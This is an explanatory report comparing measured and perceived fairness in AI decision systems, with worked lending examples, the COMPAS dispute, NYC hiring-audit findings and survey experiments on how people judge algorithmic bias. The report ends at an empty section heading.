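# Perceived and measured fairness in AI systems: why they diverge and which should guide deployment

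## What measured fairness and perceived fairness are

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Research on fairness in AI studies whether these systems treat individuals and groups as they should, using two approaches that developed largely separately. Computer scientists mostly look for measured disparity, which is a difference between groups in some statistic of a system's decisions, such as the error rate. Social scientists mostly study perceived fairness, which is how fair people judge a system or one of its decisions to be. They show people the system or decision and record their judgments, usually on a survey scale.

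Experiments suggest that measured and perceived fairness are only loosely correlated. This is a problem for the deployer, the organisation that decides to use the system on people and answers for its use. Many people may complain about a system with good fairness statistics, or nobody may complain about one whose statistics are worrying.

### Counting: a lender and two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender has a system that predicts whether a personal loan applicant will default, and it plans to refuse anyone the system flags. Before relying on the system, the lender runs a trial with 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It lends to all of them, records whom the system flagged, and waits to see who repays. Each applicant then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the system flagged them and whether they repaid.

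| What happened | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, not flagged (system right) | 720 | 560 |
| Repaid, flagged (system wrong) | 80 | 140 |
| Defaulted, flagged (system right) | 120 | 210 |
| Defaulted, not flagged (system wrong) | 80 | 90 |

*Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for fairness audits, treats error rates as a separate family of measures because computing them requires the true outcome. A lender can't learn which of the applicants it would normally reject would have repaid unless it runs an expensive trial in which it lends to everyone.

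The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome being predicted. It is 20% in group A (200 defaulters) and 30% in group B (300 defaulters). Three more rates describe what the system did.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here the loan. The system leaves 720 + 80 = 800 people unflagged in group A, so the selection rate is 80%. In group B it leaves 560 + 90 = 650 people unflagged, so the rate is 65%.

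The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags. In this example, those are the people who repaid. The system wrongly flagged 80 out of 800 of them in group A, or 10%, and 140 out of 700 in group B, or 20%, so reliable payers in group B were twice as likely to be wrongly refused.

The false negative rate is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the system fails to flag. It is 40% in group A (80 of 200 defaulters) and 30% in group B (90 of 300). So the system also approves a larger share of group A's defaulters, which favors group A if a loan that ends in default counts as a benefit.

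The two usual measures of the gap between groups' rates are the highest rate minus the lowest, where 0 means parity, and the lowest divided by the highest, where 1 means parity. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide that accompanies Fairlearn, another auditing toolkit, describes both for selection rates.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 0.81 |
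| False positive rate | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 0.75 |

A gap can look much larger or smaller depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. The two error gaps are equal when measured as differences but far apart when measured as ratios. Ratios also depend on whether one counts approvals or refusals. For the same decisions, comparing approvals (65% against 80%) gives a ratio of 0.81, while comparing refusals (20% against 35%) gives 0.57, although the difference is 15 points in both cases.

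Many people treat a ratio above 0.8 as a pass. The threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal employment law, under which a lower ratio is initial evidence of discrimination but not proof. Fairlearn warns that the rule is not valid outside that setting. The lender's system would pass on approvals even though it wrongly refuses good payers from one group at twice the rate of the other.

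A fairness metric is a formula that turns a system's decisions on several groups into a figure for comparison, and an audit is a documented test of a system against stated metrics. The three rates above are common in practice. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) covers 21 studies, published between January 2023 and March 2024, that measured the fairness of a machine-learning model. Eleven compared true positive rates (one minus the false negative rate), ten compared selection rates, and eight compared false positive and false negative rates together. None measured whether similar individuals get similar treatment. Metrics can also give conflicting results for the same system. In both groups, 60% of the people our lender's system flags go on to default, so there is no gap on that measure.

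### Asking: the four parts of perceived fairness

The four boxes don't record what it was like to apply, such as whether the lender gave a reason for the refusal or whether the applicant could correct a mistake in the file. Psychologists who study workplaces had been asking people about such things for decades before anyone asked the same questions about algorithms. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013), in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, combined 493 independent samples from that research and organised it around four parts of fairness, which apply fairly easily to the lender.

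- Distributive fairness concerns who gets what. An applicant might ask whether the people who deserved a loan got one.
- Procedural fairness concerns how the lender reaches its decisions: whether the process is consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to the applicant's input.
- Informational fairness concerns explanation. A refusal letter can be truthful and adequate, or it can be a form with a reference number on it.
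- Interpersonal fairness concerns whether the lender treats people with respect and propriety while all this goes on.

The parts are distinct, though people who rate one highly tend to rate the others highly too. Researchers use the labels less consistently than the list suggests. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies and found that some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" to mean only the choice of input data. The review itself defines interpersonal fairness as respecting privacy and not using protected data, which is very different from courtesy. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check the questions participants were asked.

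In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), for example, participants read about fictional people who had received unfavourable automated decisions. One was Sarah, a 35-year-old driver whose insurer's computer had not given her its cheapest premium. Participants then rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements such as "The factors considered in the decision were appropriate" (procedural fairness) and "The individual deserved this outcome given their circumstances or behaviour" (distributive fairness). Another statement, on whether they understood how the decision was made, measured informational fairness.

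Two details of that study show that fairness ratings depend on what people are asked and how they interpret it. In early testing, people thought the fairness statements were indirectly asking whether they agreed with the decision, so the researchers added a plain statement of agreement before them to keep the two separate. They also dropped the statements about personal treatment, partly because these made little sense for an imaginary encounter with a computer. But participants still brought up treatment in the interviews. Several found it undignified for a machine to judge a person, and the complaint in the paper's title came from one of them. The researchers concluded that this part of fairness may well apply to algorithms, but that their five statements could not measure it.

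Other surveys ask a single question, such as "how fair was this decision?". Starke and colleagues counted seven such studies. A lender who gets a low score on that question can't tell whether people dislike the result, the method or the letter. Sixteen studies adapted longer scales from research on human decisions, and as of 2021 there was no validated multidimensional scale made for algorithms.

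Longer scales at least let researchers check internal consistency, meaning whether people's answers to different items rise and fall together. In the hiring experiment reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants answered six items on a seven-point scale, including separate ones on fairness to job-seekers and fairness to the employer. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as internal consistency increases, was 0.91. A high alpha supports the questionnaire's reliability but doesn't show whether the algorithm has equal error rates.

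Some survey items closely resemble fairness metrics. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated, from -3 to 3, whether people from different demographic groups with similar qualifications have equal chances of getting hired in their country. This is a question of fact, so a respondent can be wrong about it. The survey also covers whether hiring treats candidates with respect, a question that comparing error rates could not settle.

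### Decision subjects, bystanders and experts

The lender also has to choose whom to ask, and its applicants are the most obvious choice. They are decision subjects, people about whom the system makes or informs a decision, and they know how the lender treated them. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), for example, participants were interviewed by an AI and then rated the procedure and the outcome. Four separate items covered whether they believed their own ethnicity or gender had influenced their treatment and result. Keeping these items separate from the other ratings makes sense, since someone can find an interview unfair without suspecting prejudice. However, each decision subject has seen only their own case and has a stake in it. Two of the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed found that people rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour.

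Bystanders judge decisions about someone else, so they have less at stake and often know less about what the experience is like. In the larger online study by Binns and colleagues, only a quarter of the 325 participants had ever applied for a loan. Much of the evidence on how people see algorithmic lending comes from respondents like these, so lenders can learn more from it about public opinion than about their customers.

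Experts, such as the engineers who build these systems, may have seen the four boxes, and they tend to face different questions. *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process* (2025) proposes a scale for both practitioners and users, based on transparency, accountability and representativeness in how a system is made. A loan applicant would struggle to judge some of that. An affected group is everyone who bears a system's effects, whether or not they use it. It can include people the lender would normally place outside all three roles, such as the family that was counting on the loan.

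### Four cases for the deployer

Put the audit and the survey together, and the lender can find itself in any of four positions.

| | People feel unfairly treated | People do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit finds a disparity** | Complaints with figures behind them | Harm that nobody reports |
| **Audit finds no disparity** | Protest, lost applicants, perhaps a fault the audit missed | No visible reason to stop |

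If the lender finds a disparity and also receives complaints, it knows it has to act. It may need two separate fixes, because closing the gap in false positive rates would not help applicants who never got an explanation, and better letters explaining its decisions would not get a loan for any of the 140 reliable payers in group B.

A disparity is easier to tolerate when nobody complains, but it is no better for those 140 people. Each of them knows only about their own refusal and cannot see that the lender refused 80 reliable payers in group A, out of a larger total. If the refusal letters are courteous, the results of the lender's survey may be quite favourable.

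Such a gap can have legal consequences in the United States, though the law is unsettled. In July 2025, the student-loan lender Earnest Operations reached a $2.5 million settlement with Massachusetts (Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting would disproportionately harm non-white and non-citizen borrowers. The settlement also covers other alleged violations.

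Federal credit law has since moved the other way. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could break the law through its unequal effects alone (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change was due to take effect 90 days after publication (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). On October 29, two organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center sued to stop it (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, National Consumer Law Center, 2026). A lender with our invented figures could not be sure today what liability it would face in federal court.

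Perceived unfairness does harm even when an audit finds no problem. Starke and colleagues describe a survey on automated university admissions in which students who saw the process and its results as unfair were more inclined to protest. Those who objected to the process were also more likely to say they would leave, and those who objected to the results thought less of the university. Research on hiring linked feeling disrespected to a greater willingness to sue. Much of this is what people say they would do, and fewer will do it. Still, in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) count a system that meets its formal criteria but strikes people as unjust as a failure, because those people will not trust or accept it. The complaints may also identify unfairness that the audit missed. For example, the audit may have compared men with women when the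 problem affects older applicants.

If the audit finds no unfairness and nobody objects, the lender has no visible reason to delay deployment. But how reassuring this is depends on which groups the lender compared and whom it asked. For example, a survey of current customers leaves out everyone the system rejected.

### Two kinds of evidence

Fairlearn describes fairness as an "unobservable theoretical construct", which means nobody can measure it directly. Even a correctly computed metric may not capture what people mean by fairness, and the same is true of a survey scale. A survey should therefore not be treated as a rough estimate of what an audit measures, or an audit as the truth behind a survey.

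A gap in false positive rates is evidence of a pattern across 2,000 decisions, whether or not anyone noticed it. Low ratings are evidence of how the system and the lender's conduct came across to particular people, including on matters such as explanation and respect, which Lindermayr and colleagues think formal metrics are especially likely to miss. The lender cannot infer an error rate from an average rating of two out of five. It also cannot assume that halving the gap will raise ratings, because the applicants have never seen the table.

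## How an audit produces a fairness figure

Before anyone could do the counting in the lender's audit, someone had to decide which groups to compare, what to treat as the outcome, whose records to use, which metric to compute and how big a gap would be worrying. Competent people can disagree about each of these choices, and any of them can change the audit's verdict.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every such audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all.

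### Which groups to compare

Take 400 loan applicants who would all repay, and suppose the system wrongly refuses 50 of them.

| Wrongly refused | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 25 of 200 |
| Older | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 25 of 200 |
| Total | 25 of 200 | 25 of 200 | 50 of 400 |

An auditor who compares women with men, or younger with older applicants, finds identical false positive rates. The auditor has to combine gender and age to see that younger women and older men face four times the error rate of everyone else.

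The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to report figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits contained at least one selection-rate ratio below 0.8, the threshold for concern under the four-fifths rule. Every low ratio came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, so auditors who compared only men and women would have found none.

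The law doesn't cover age or disability. It also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants from the results.

### What to count as the outcome

Some outcomes, such as loan defaults, are easy to record. Often the outcome that matters is harder to observe, so both the system and its auditor use a proxy for it.

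The best-known case is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial system that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The system predicted each patient's healthcare costs over the following year, and hospitals took high predicted costs as a sign of high need. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

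An audit that checked scores against cost would have found little wrong, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Checking scores against health reveals a large disparity. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. The results differ because spending understated how ill Black patients were. They generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions.

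Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data to isolate the effect of choosing a different outcome to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% under the model that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

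### Whose records to use

Few deployers will run a trial like the lender's, so most audits rely on records from the system's past use. In the New York collection, 75% of audit reports used this historical data and 16% used test data, which the law permits when an employer has too few records. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell what the rest used.

Some of the test data was odd. In one case, the applicants were fake and their scores were randomly generated, so the results could have little bearing on how the tool treats real people. In another, every group in the data had exactly the same selection rate.

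Historical data has a different weakness, because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore, in principle, rely on an audit that contains no data on its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that the audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington include results from the same underlying analyses.

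In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those who had. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to group B. The ratio is 0.9, which passes comfortably. But suppose there were also 50 applicants whose group was not recorded. If all 50 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's true selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 95 out of 150, for a ratio of about 1.27.

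Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. The lower bound fell below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. The researchers recognise that applicants with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. If they had the same mix as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%, so many passes would still depend on the missing data.

### When metrics conflict: the COMPAS dispute

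The choice of metric has caused the most argument, because some metrics can't agree with each other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who actually have the predicted outcome. The equation holds within any group, for any system that sorts people into flagged and unflagged, because it follows arithmetically from the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

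In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 have the outcome. A system with a false negative rate of 0.3 catches 70% of them, or 350. If its PPV is 0.8, those 350 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags 87.5 people on average. The other 500 people don't have the outcome, so the false positive rate is 87.5/500, or 17.5%.

A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.2, with the other two figures unchanged. The system catches 140 of the 200 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 35 of the 800 without it, a false positive rate of about 4.4%. Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system misses the same share of true cases, but someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group.

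Flagging fewer people in the first group could lower its false positive rate to 4.4% while keeping the PPV at 0.8, but the system would then miss 82.5% of the people in that group with the outcome, up from 30%. The gap would move from the false positive rate to the false negative rate. Apart from special cases such as perfect prediction, a system with equal PPVs and unequal base rates must have a gap in at least one of these rates.

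COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups, meaning that the positive predictive values (PPVs) matched. Other critics of ProPublica pointed to calibration within groups, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group.

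Chouldechova analyzed the same records, covering 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, and found that both sides' figures were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had similar PPVs for the two groups, but its error rates differed widely between them. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Given those base rates, the equation implies that equal PPVs and equal false negative rates would by themselves make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, which widened the gap.

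A substantial gap remains even when the threshold for "high risk" is raised to 7. Some critics had suggested that threshold because they thought ProPublica's, which counted any score above 4 as high risk, was too low.

The dispute was about which of two true figures matters, which can't be settled with the equation. The answer depends largely on what happens to the people the system flags. If a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated high risk, then with the invented rates above, people in the first group who would never have reoffended serve on average about 1.6 months more than their counterparts in the second (12 months times the 13-point gap). If the court instead offers flagged people help with staying out of trouble, those wrongly flagged get help they didn't need, which is a much milder problem.

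### Equal treatment, unequal error rates

Error rates can also differ between groups when a system applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose a lender refuses all applicants whose risk of default is above 50%, whatever their group. The groups' error rates will still usually differ, because their members' risks are spread differently. This is called the problem of infra-marginality, after the margin, the cut-off at which a decision flips. If a lender held one group to a harsher standard, the difference would show in its decisions about applicants near the cut-off, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it.

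*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual case, in which the groups' base rates differ. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden showed that the same thing can happen when base rates are equal, and drew a stronger conclusion.

He imagines people who each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. An algorithm predicts heads if that chance is above 0.5. The people have been randomly assigned to two rooms, and the algorithm doesn't use that information. It's hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to anyone.

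Say that room A holds 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125, while room B holds 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land just as often as their labels imply, each room gets 10 heads and 10 tails. The audit then comes out like this:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
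| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The rooms have the same base rate but differ on every other metric except calibration within groups, which holds because a coin marked 0.6 lands heads 60% of the time in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness, because this algorithm is fair yet violates them all.

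Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) answered him in *People Are Not Coins*. A coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a credit score describes an applicant based on how borrowers with similar records behaved. Someone who would have repaid can therefore lose a loan because of what those borrowers did. Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for predictions like credit scores.

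The example is also hard to apply to banks and courts for a more practical reason. Hedden stipulates that the labels are true, but a lender has no labels, and one reason to audit a score is to find out whether it can be trusted in that way. In the hospital study, patients' scores were well calibrated to the wrong thing. So Hedden's argument seems to defeat the claim that an error-rate gap proves unfairness, but the gap is still a reason to look for a cause.

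The cause of a difference in base rates is often disputed too. Tong and colleagues point out that the difference between Black and White defendants might reflect unrepresentative samples, unobserved crimes, or police who watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. If policing explains the difference, a system that accurately reproduces the base rates also reproduces the effects of that policing. They surveyed people about unequal accuracy partly because data analysis alone can't settle which differences are legitimate.

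### How large a gap, and how sure

Someone must then decide how large a gap matters. New York's law requires the ratio but sets no minimum, so readers tend to apply the four-fifths rule themselves.

When there are few applicants, a single decision can change whether a tool passes the rule. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is exactly 0.8, which passes. If it advances 39 women instead, the ratio is 0.78 and the tool fails. The 95% confidence interval for the first ratio, which is the range of underlying ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. A sample of 200 applicants is therefore too small to show whether the tool favours men heavily or women slightly.

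More data narrows the range, but auditors can still disagree because they apply different tests. With 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the ratio is still 0.8, but the interval now runs from about 0.73 to 0.88. An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule passes the tool, while one who tests whether chance could explain the gap concludes that it almost certainly couldn't and reports a disparity. With tiny samples, the results can reverse. If the counts are 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of 0.6 fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could easily explain the gap. The lender's 10-point gap in false positive rates has an interval of roughly 6 to 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

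### Local Law 144 in practice

The calculations New York requires of employers are fairly modest. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and its ratio to the highest group's rate, which the rules call the "impact ratio". For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. The employer posts a summary on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must be independent. The rule text in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* excludes anyone who helped build or use the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

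The law does not require error rates. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's own term, "bias audit", because the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. Using the median can also mislead. If half of each group scores above it, the impact ratio is a perfect 1, even if an employer that interviews only the top 20 of 200 applicants takes 15 from one group and 5 from an equally large one.

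Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. An employer that published neither hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the law covers only tools that carry substantial weight in the decision, and employers judge whether theirs do.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The responsible city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and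 75% of the calls never reached the department.

That may be changing. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff, and a commissioner who treats algorithmic decision-making as an early priority.

The European Union has taken a broader but slower approach. Its AI Act treats CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk uses, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out, and requires providers of high-risk systems to have ways of detecting, preventing and correcting bias. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, these rules will start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed both dates this year, partly because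 the technical standards were late, and most of those standards are still in development.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does address one of the gaps in the New York audits. Auditors need sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to compare groups, and the regulation lets deployers as well as providers process this data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias.

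### Picking the favourable figure

With this many choices, a deployer that wants a good result can usually find one. Four metrics, three ways of dividing people into groups, two definitions of the outcome and two time periods give 48 possible figures. All 48 can be correct, and the deployer can publish the most favorable one. Our lender could truthfully publish its equal PPVs and its approval ratio and leave out the false positive rates.

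Gerchick and colleagues note that critics of hiring audits call this "discrimination-hacking", after p-hacking, where researchers try many analyses and report the one that reached statistical significance. Employers can also be selective after the audit, when they decide whether to post it. The researchers whose work Consumer Reports describes suspected that this was happening in New York, because the published audits looked better than other evidence on hiring tools would suggest. An employer's lawyers might well prefer breaking the publication rule to posting a document that a rejected candidate could use in court. This is an inference, as nobody outside the companies has seen the unpublished audits.

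Asking whether the deployer specified its metric, groups and threshold before it saw the results is a partial defence against a figure chosen to look fair, though it is harder to decide who should specify them.

### What a pass establishes

If a hiring tool passes a New York audit on real data, it selected the listed groups at similar rates among the applicants whose race and sex the auditor knew. This is useful because a large gap would have been a reason to stop and investigate, and an employer that has never calculated these rates doesn't know whether its tool has one.

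The fairness figure doesn't measure how well the tool chooses people. Given enough applicants, a tool that scored them at random would pass easily, because everyone would have the same chance. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

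Passing an audit also doesn't show that a tool is fair to groups the auditor left out, at an employer with a different cut-off, or for next year's applicants. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems*, Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues (2021) list a system's users as a possible source of bias, since they may misread its output or use it inappropriately. An audit of the tool won't detect a recruiter who overrides its recommendations only for candidates he likes.

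## How closely perceived fairness follows measured disparity

To test whether people notice a disparity, researchers randomly assign each participant to a more equal or less equal version of a system and ask how fair it is. In most of these experiments, the less equal version gets only slightly lower ratings on average, and the drop comes mainly from participants whom the disparity disadvantages. This suggests that perceived fairness does not follow measured disparity closely, since nearly everyone would then rate the less equal version clearly lower.

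### One decision, with the error rates on display

For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read a description of how the algorithm was built and saw a table of its error rates. In one version, every group's error rate was between 6.2% and 6.5%. In the other, the error rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for White workers and 6.4% for Asian workers. Workers had to pass a quiz on what they had read before they could continue.

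The workers then guessed whether they would pass, submitted their worker IDs, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their records, and received a randomly assigned result. The 579 people who remained after an attention check rated the process on the six-item, seven-point scale described earlier.

Workers who "failed" gave ratings 1.03 points lower than workers who "passed" (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25). Workers who saw the uneven table gave ratings 0.40 points lower than those who saw the even one (0.18 to 0.62). A randomly assigned result therefore changed ratings more than twice as much as a table showing four times as many errors for women as for men. This is one of the clearest measurements of the effect of outcome favourability, which is whether a decision went the way the person judging it wanted. The 70 workers with a postgraduate degree rated the algorithm about the same whether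 they passed or failed, while those without a bachelor's degree reacted most strongly to their result.

A model that used each worker's result and their own guess about it accounted for about 16% of the variation in ratings (adjusted R-squared 0.161). Adding which table the worker saw raised this only to about 18% (0.177). A single rating is therefore a very poor clue to whether the algorithm was biased. If we picked one worker at random from each group, the one who saw the uneven table would give the lower rating only about 57% of the time, assuming the ratings are roughly normally distributed.

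R-squared depends on how large a contrast the researchers build into the experiment and on how much people differ for unrelated reasons, so a low value doesn't show that people hardly care about group bias. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, so a 0.4-point difference between two halves of the sample could explain only about 2% of the variation, however reliable that difference was. Wang and colleagues tested only one uneven table, and a more extreme one might have mattered more. Ratings track disparity loosely from person to person, but the average rating did move in the expected direction.

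The average is less helpful to a deployer, who has only one version of the system and no other to compare it with. On these estimates, an algorithm that had the uneven error rates and passed 70% of workers would get about the same average rating as one that had even error rates and passed 30%.

Two features of the design make the 0.40 hard to interpret. The workers guessed their results after seeing the table, and the researchers then controlled for those guesses. One participant expected to fail because the table showed that the algorithm did badly on women and older people, and controlling for her guess removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The table also didn't show what kind of errors the algorithm made. A high error rate for women could mean that it failed good workers or passed weak ones, which may be why women reacted to the table no more strongly than men did.

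The effect also depended on who was said to have built the algorithm. The uneven table lowered ratings by about a full point when the description named an outside company, but made almost no difference when it named the site's own staff. The model included ten such interactions, so this result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, people can see the same measured disparity as serious or trivial depending on who seems responsible for it.

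### Ten rounds with an AI lender

Borrowers often deal with a lender repeatedly and can stop whenever they like. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) studied this with a game in *Understanding Decision Subjects’ Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*. Each of 809 players ran an imaginary small business and was randomly assigned a credit score and a group, red or blue. For up to ten rounds, players could apply for a loan from a bank that used an AI model. An application cost 50 coins and an approval paid 100, and the researchers converted leftover coins into real money. After each application, players saw their own result and a chart of the bank's decisions on at least 1,000 simulated applicants, split by group.

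| Chance of approval | High credit score | Low credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal version, both groups | 70% | 30% |
| Unequal version, red group | 90% | 40% |
| Unequal version, blue group | 50% | 20% |

At the end, the players rated the bank's system on six statements, for a total between 6 and 30. On average, the unequal version scored 0.12 points lower than the equal one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But this average combines two opposite reactions. Blue players rated the unequal version 0.68 points below the equal one, while red players rated it 0.57 points above, although the red players' figure could be due to chance. The red players who raised their ratings the most were those with low credit scores, who were the least qualified for the loans they were getting.

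In a second experiment with 636 new players, every player was in the red group and had a 70% or 30% chance of approval, depending on their credit score. Only the blue group's chances varied. The players gave their highest ratings to the version in which the blue group did better than their own. Some comments suggest this was because they judged the bank by how many people it approved overall. One player wrote that most applicants with high scores "were getting their loans approved which is fair".

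A metric that subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's gives a gap of the same size whether a bank raises the blue group's chances by 20 points or lowers them by 20. Players in this game judged the two cases differently. A system with a disparity could seem fairer to them than one without it, as long as the disparity came from raising someone else's chances.

In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) let players pay five coins for a chance to raise their credit score before applying. In the equal version, the chance of approval rose from 15% at the lowest score to 85% at the highest. The unequal version raised that chance by 10 percentage points for one group and lowered it by 10 for the other. The three studies had 368, 713 and 416 participants. The second included two separate games, one in which low scores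 were easy to raise and one in which they were hard to raise. The third grouped players by their real gender instead of as red or blue, and favoured men.

The table shows each game's fairness rating in the unequal version minus its rating in the equal version. Bold differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Game | Players | All players | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first experiment | 809 | −0.12 | **−0.68** |
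| 2024, all scores equally easy to raise | 368 | −0.59 | **−1.41** |
| 2024, low scores easy to raise | 328 | −0.34 | −0.63 |
| 2024, low scores hard to raise | 385 | **−1.45** | **−2.14** |
| 2024, real gender | 416 | −0.45 | **−1.38** |

Only one of the four 2024 games shows a dependable effect of inequality on players as a whole. But all four estimates are drops in ratings, and their precision-weighted average is a drop of about 0.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.2. So the effect is probably real but small, about 3% of the rating scale's range.

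We would expect an effect of that size if the disfavoured half of the players marked the bank down and the favoured half didn't mind. In the gender game, men rated the biased bank at 18.92 on average, almost the same as the 18.90 players gave the unbiased bank, while women rated the biased bank at 17.30. Deployers should therefore compare the groups' ratings, because reporting only the overall average misses much of what a survey can reveal about disparity.

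### Continued use as a sign of fairness

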